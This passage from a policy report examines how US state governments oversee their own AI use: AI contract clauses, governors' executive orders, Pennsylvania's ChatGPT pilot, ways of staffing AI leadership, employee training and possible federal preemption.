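Defining the outcome first is good advice, but the agency has to choose the right outcome. MiDAS was a success if measured by the amount of fraud it found, but a disaster if measured by the share of its accusations that were correct. California offers a better example of this approach. The state picked five uses for generative AI, including translation and health facility inspections, and asked vendors for ideas without the usual technical specifications, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *State governments seek to leverage AI's promise while mitigating its hazards* (2025). This makes sense when officials don't know what the market can offer,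 but they still need to decide how they will measure success before they see a demonstration.

Involving several agencies helps when a system uses another agency's records, because that agency's staff are more likely to notice when an import has gone wrong. Long-term budgets matter because monitoring and human review cost money every year. In NASCIO's 2026 survey, 56% of AI officials said their states had no dedicated AI budget.

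Buying a small pilot is a sensible way to test a vendor's claims, but a pilot that stops people's benefits can do serious harm, and the federal exemption for pilots removes required checks even when people face that risk. For fraud detection, the agency can run the software alongside its usual process and compare the results without acting on the software's output. This lets the agency learn the error rate without putting claimants at risk.

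States have been slower to change their contracts than to list their AI systems. In NASTD's 2025 survey, 27% had preferred contract language for AI, up from 9% in 2024, and 62% were still considering it, the same share as the year before. That summer, 41% of CIOs told NASCIO they had procurement terms and contract provisions for generative AI, and 41% said they required software providers to disclose generative AI. When NASCIO asked how states used generative AI in their own IT purchasing, three mentioned adding AI clauses to contracts.

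The Federation of American Scientists analyzed thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3% addressed transparency, and 2.4% addressed fairness and accountability. Counting provisions is a crude measure, since one well-written clause can give an agency all the testing rights it needs. But some of these contracts last a decade or more, so an agency that leaves out that clause may have to wait years to add it. The federation recommends standard clauses based on the NIST framework and a stricter purchasing review for riskier systems.

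## Who should be in charge of AI in a state government, and what can a governor order?

Inventories and impact assessments do little unless someone has the authority to run them and to stop a system that fails. The Center has not recommended who should have this authority. In two briefings for governors' legal counsel, it described what governors had already ordered. Most of the evidence on how states staff the work comes from other organizations.

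### What governors' AI orders contain

NGA's *Briefing on Legal and Regulatory Considerations for States Related to Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2024, gives a fuller description. Nearly all the orders it covers set up a task force or similar body to study AI in state government. Members generally include the state's technology, information, data, privacy or innovation chiefs. Some orders add the governor's homeland security adviser, or officials from education, commerce and budget agencies. A few include the attorney general's office or members of the legislature.

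Most orders focus on the responsible use of generative AI in state operations. The task force must find out how agencies already use AI, where it could make government more efficient, and what harm it might do. It then sends the governor a report or action plan, which may include an inventory. Many orders also require training for state employees. At least one requires every agency to pick an employee to become its AI expert. This costs little and seems useful, since a central team can't know every program's records.

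Most of these deliverables are documents, so an agency can comply without changing how it uses AI. A deadline to assess risky systems or switch them off, like the one federal agencies faced in April 2026, would be a much stronger requirement. NGA's summary doesn't mention such a deadline in any state's order.

In February 2024, NGA counted "at least a dozen" governors with AI orders. Its April 2025 briefing listed fourteen states: California, Oregon and Washington on the West Coast; Wisconsin in the Midwest; Alabama, Maryland, Mississippi, Oklahoma and Virginia in the South; and Maine, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island in the Northeast. NGA had published no newer count by early December 2026, but the total is now at least fifteen because Missouri's *Executive Order 26-02* calls for a framework for using AI in state operations.

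The real number is probably much higher. Govern For America's *AI x Talent* (2025), an interview study by a nonprofit that places recent graduates in government jobs, counted AI task forces in 32 states by February 2025 and reported that governors created most of them by executive order. That would already mean at least seventeen. In September 2026, governors in five states issued orders or took other steps to set AI standards, according to Sloan. One of the five, Illinois, is not on NGA's list.

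A state can also govern AI without an order from the governor. Legislatures in at least eight states set up their own task forces. A report from the University of California, Berkeley found some form of AI governance in 43 states, though its scope and openness vary widely, according to StateScoop's *States move to formalize AI governance as adoption expands, report finds*.

A governor's order has limits even within the state. *State Leadership in Public Sector AI Governance* (Anex-Ries and Dwyer, 2025) lists appointing senior officials and setting budget priorities among a governor's powers, but legislators approve the budget. A governor can therefore appoint a chief AI officer immediately but may wait years for the money to hire the officer's staff.

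A successor can also cancel an order. Donald Trump canceled Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, although OMB's later rules still rely on the chief AI officers that Biden's order required. New governors will soon be able to cancel state orders in the same way. NGA's *ICYMI* (2026) describes a November forum that 19 governors-elect attended.

### Pennsylvania's order, from instruction to result

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro's 2023 order directed agencies to explore uses of generative AI responsibly. Harrison MacRae, the state's director of emerging technologies, administers its Generative AI Governing Board and led the first large test, a pilot of ChatGPT Enterprise announced in January 2024. Over the next year, 175 employees from 14 agencies took part, about half of whom had never used ChatGPT. The state collected feedback every two weeks and, StateScoop reports, barred participants from entering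 sensitive or personally identifiable information.

Participants estimated that they saved an average of 95 minutes a day on administrative tasks such as drafting emails and summarizing long documents, according to Govern For America. That would be a remarkable saving, about a fifth of a 7.5-hour day. More than 85% rated the experience as somewhat or very positive. The pilot is better evidence that employees liked ChatGPT than that the state got a fifth more work out of them, because people are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken, and Govern For America mentions no comparison with staff who worked without the tool. It also doesn't report how many errors the tool made.

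After the pilot, the state's Office of Administration set out to buy a vetted set of generative tools, and ChatGPT Enterprise has since reached far more employees than took part in the pilot. The order's instruction was broad and could easily have produced only a report, so it probably helped that one official was responsible for carrying it out.

### Four ways to staff the work

| Arrangement | Main job | Staffing | Examples |
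|---|---|---|---|
| Task force | Sets goals and builds support, usually for a limited time | Officials and outside volunteers | 32 states by February 2025 |
| AI duties added to an existing post | Gives one official responsibility without a new position | No new staff at first | Georgia, Vermont, Arizona, Pennsylvania |
| Separate chief AI officer | Leads strategy full time | One senior post, often with a plan for deputies | Maryland, New York, Texas |
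| Center of excellence | Writes policy, runs pilots and rolls out tools | Budget requests are generally for three to five people | Nine of the thirteen states in the 2025 study |

States often combine these arrangements. Most of the details come from Govern For America, which interviewed thirteen state offices between September 2024 and March 2025. It chose states that already had someone leading on AI, so the study can't show how a state fares without one. Microsoft helped pay for the research, though Govern For America says it kept full editorial control. Govern For America also runs a fellowship program, so its recommendation that philanthropies pay for fellows to work on state AI teams should carry somewhat less weight.

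A task force is inexpensive and brings in people from outside the technology office. Its main weakness is that it is temporary, so it can't review systems that agencies want to buy after it disbands. Vermont's legislature ordered the first state AI task force in 2018. The group met for about two years and wrote a useful report, but officials returned to it only after ChatGPT came out in 2022. The legislature then followed the report's advice and created a permanent AI council and division.

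Vermont gave the AI role to its chief data officer, Josiah Raiche, who became chief data and AI officer, and other staff took on AI work part time. As of April 2025 the state had created no new full-time positions for this work, although it was hiring for its first. Even so, Vermont develops and deploys ten to fifteen new AI tools a year. Georgia gave the role to its digital chief, Nikhil Deshpande, and Arizona to its head of data science.

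The data office is a sensible place for the role, because poor records cause many projects to fail. When one state tried to have AI draft parts of police reports, the model had difficulty distinguishing between an officer drawing a gun during an incident and finding one in a car afterward. Adding the role to an existing post takes up the official's time. One AI lead told Govern For America that they had no capacity to look at what other states were doing.

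A separate chief AI officer can focus entirely on AI, but these posts are very new. Maryland appointed Nishant Shah as senior adviser for responsible AI in October 2023, and a year later began hiring a policy manager and a product manager to support him. None of the other twelve states in the study had yet hired a director only for AI. New York appointed Shreya Amin in March 2025, and Texas moved its chief information security officer, Tony Sauerhoff, into the role, according to Route Fifty's *Still early days for state chief AI officers*. Oklahoma followed in November 2025 with a combined chief AI and technology officer.

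Steven Mills of Boston Consulting Group told Route Fifty that someone must be in charge of AI, even if that person has several other jobs. In his firm's survey of states, 39% called the lack of a cohesive statewide strategy the top internal barrier to adopting AI. The firm sells strategy advice, but the complaint is plausible. It supports naming one responsible person, which a state can do without creating a new post.

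New York shows that an appointment alone settles little. The state comptroller criticized New York's AI policy about a month after Amin started the job, and a year later Sofi found that the safeguards on the state's AI assistant were still unexplained.

Few states can afford an AI expert in every agency, which is the case for a center of excellence. Govern For America suggests staffing it with a director who has at least six years' experience, a policy manager for responsible use and a product manager for useful applications, but gives no salaries. Many AI leads expected to wait several budget cycles for the positions, and existing centers already received more proposals than they could handle. Part of the center's job is to turn projects down, since one state ran ten to fifteen pilots and half failed.

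The proposed structure is flawed because the policy manager and the product manager report to the same director, who reports to the state's chief information officer. If the director's success depends on how many tools agencies adopt, the policy manager will find it hard to block a tool. The federal rules have a similar problem, because they let an agency's chief AI officer waive required checks.

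Anex-Ries and Dwyer of the Center for Democracy and Technology argue that decisions about AI too often stay within technology offices. They want state auditors to lead independent oversight, civil rights officers to handle discrimination complaints, and agency lawyers to oversee AI contracts. Michigan's experience supports them, since the state auditor documented how rarely the unemployment system's fraud findings were upheld on appeal. But a project with six reviewers can stall, or each reviewer can assume that another has checked the data.

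For a state with only a few AI systems, adding the role to an existing post looks like the best start. A full-time officer makes sense once the reviews take up most of someone's week. In either case, the governor's order should give someone outside the technology office the power to block the launch of a high-risk AI system. NASCIO's 2026 survey found that many state AI officials can't enforce their states' policies, and a more impressive title would not give them that power.

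### Training the staff

New Jersey's October 2023 executive order committed the state to training its employees in AI. The state and InnovateUS, a nonprofit that teaches public employees, developed an online course on writing prompts, identifying low-risk uses, and protecting data. The course opened in July 2024, alongside the state's own chatbot. By March 2025, more than 11,000 state workers had used the course and other states had begun adapting it, according to Govern For America.

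State AI leads recommended live workshops, and New Jersey now runs them for whole agencies. In one small state, 3% of the workforce came to an optional session, which officials took as a sign of demand. Many of the other 97% will presumably use AI tools anyway. Attendance is also a weak measure of whether training works, because it doesn't show whether fewer people paste confidential records into a chatbot. Colorado and Pennsylvania take the safer approach of requiring training before an employee gets access.

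A single course also goes out of date. Arizona issued its first generative AI policy in March 2024 and revised it that October, partly to spell out employees' responsibilities for data protection, security and privacy. Another state's AI lead described revising the guidelines every six months. For cases the rules don't cover, Vermont's Raiche tells managers to imagine that an investigative reporter has called about what they are doing and ask whether it would make a good or bad story.

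Training can also help a state recruit AI staff. In 2024, Massachusetts worked with Northeastern University to mentor 15 students who were building a chatbot for passengers of the Boston area's paratransit service. The students found that passengers wanted to talk to a person, so they instead built a tool to help call center staff find answers faster. Three or four of the students later joined the state's AI team.

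### The working group's roadmap

The Center may eventually give its own advice on staffing in *A Roadmap for Governors on AI & the Future of Work*. NGA says governors' advisers from more than 20 states have met throughout 2026 to develop it. Four parts are planned. Three cover the technology, current policy, and policy options for the wider labor market. The fourth covers how governors can, in the words of NGA's earlier project page, "lead by example in developing AI-enabled state government workforce and organizational models". That could include who should be in charge of AI, but the wording suggests that NGA is more interested in redesigning agencies around AI than in overseeing AI.

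The roadmap was due in November 2026 but had apparently not come out by early December, so its advice can't be assessed yet.

The delay matters because the document is partly for governors who take office in 2027. They are choosing senior officials and preparing budgets now, and NGA says their November forum included several budget planning sessions. A request for an AI team would have to go into one of those budgets, so advice that arrives in the new year may be too late for the first one.

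At the working group's roundtable in early 2026, advisers asked how to keep a strategy current when AI changes faster than most task forces can follow, and how to explain the difference between AI and automation to legislators who propose safeguards. The second question matters a lot for agencies, because a law limited to systems that learn from data could miss a badly written rule for flagging fraud. The advisers also made it a priority to define each participant's role in adopting AI. NGA's account of the roundtable doesn't include answers to these questions.

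### What federal law could change

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on many subjects. In a framework published in March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens. According to NGA's summary, the proposal would exempt rules for a state's own use of AI in procurement and public services. Even if Congress adopted all of it, a governor could still order agencies to list their AI systems, test them before launch and keep confidential data out of public chatbots.

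The limits are less clear when a purchasing rule affects how a company builds its product. In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered that AI tools used by California protect privacy, support civil rights and reduce bias, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws*. A requirement to test the tool California is buying looks like ordinary procurement. But if a state refused to buy from any company that had not tested all its models in a certain way, a company could argue that the state was regulating AI development, which the framework would forbid. A condition is probably safer the more closely it concerns the product the agency will use.

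The Trump administration is already pressuring states over their AI laws without new legislation from Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Earlier in 2025, the Senate had rejected a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. A rule about what caseworkers may type into a chatbot seems an unlikely target because it doesn't burden private businesses. A governor who combines such rules with duties for private companies takes more of a risk.

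The principles NGA published on November 22, 2026 come from its Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance. According to NGA, Moore leads the council with Mike Braun of Indiana, Josh Stein of North Carolina and Spencer Cox of Utah. The principles are the governors' policy positions, separate from the Center's advice to agencies, and they cover much more than agency operations. For example, they call for independent safety reviews of advanced models and for rules that don't favor large companies over small ones.

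According to Stanciuc, the governors want flexibility to protect residents and to govern how people and organizations use AI within each state's responsibilities. This would include governing private businesses' use of AI, where the White House wants to restrict the states. The two sides appear to disagree very little about a state's control over its own agencies. The principles don't cover who should hold that control inside a state, but under them safeguards should match credible evidence of risk, and governments should review those safeguards regularly as the technology changes.
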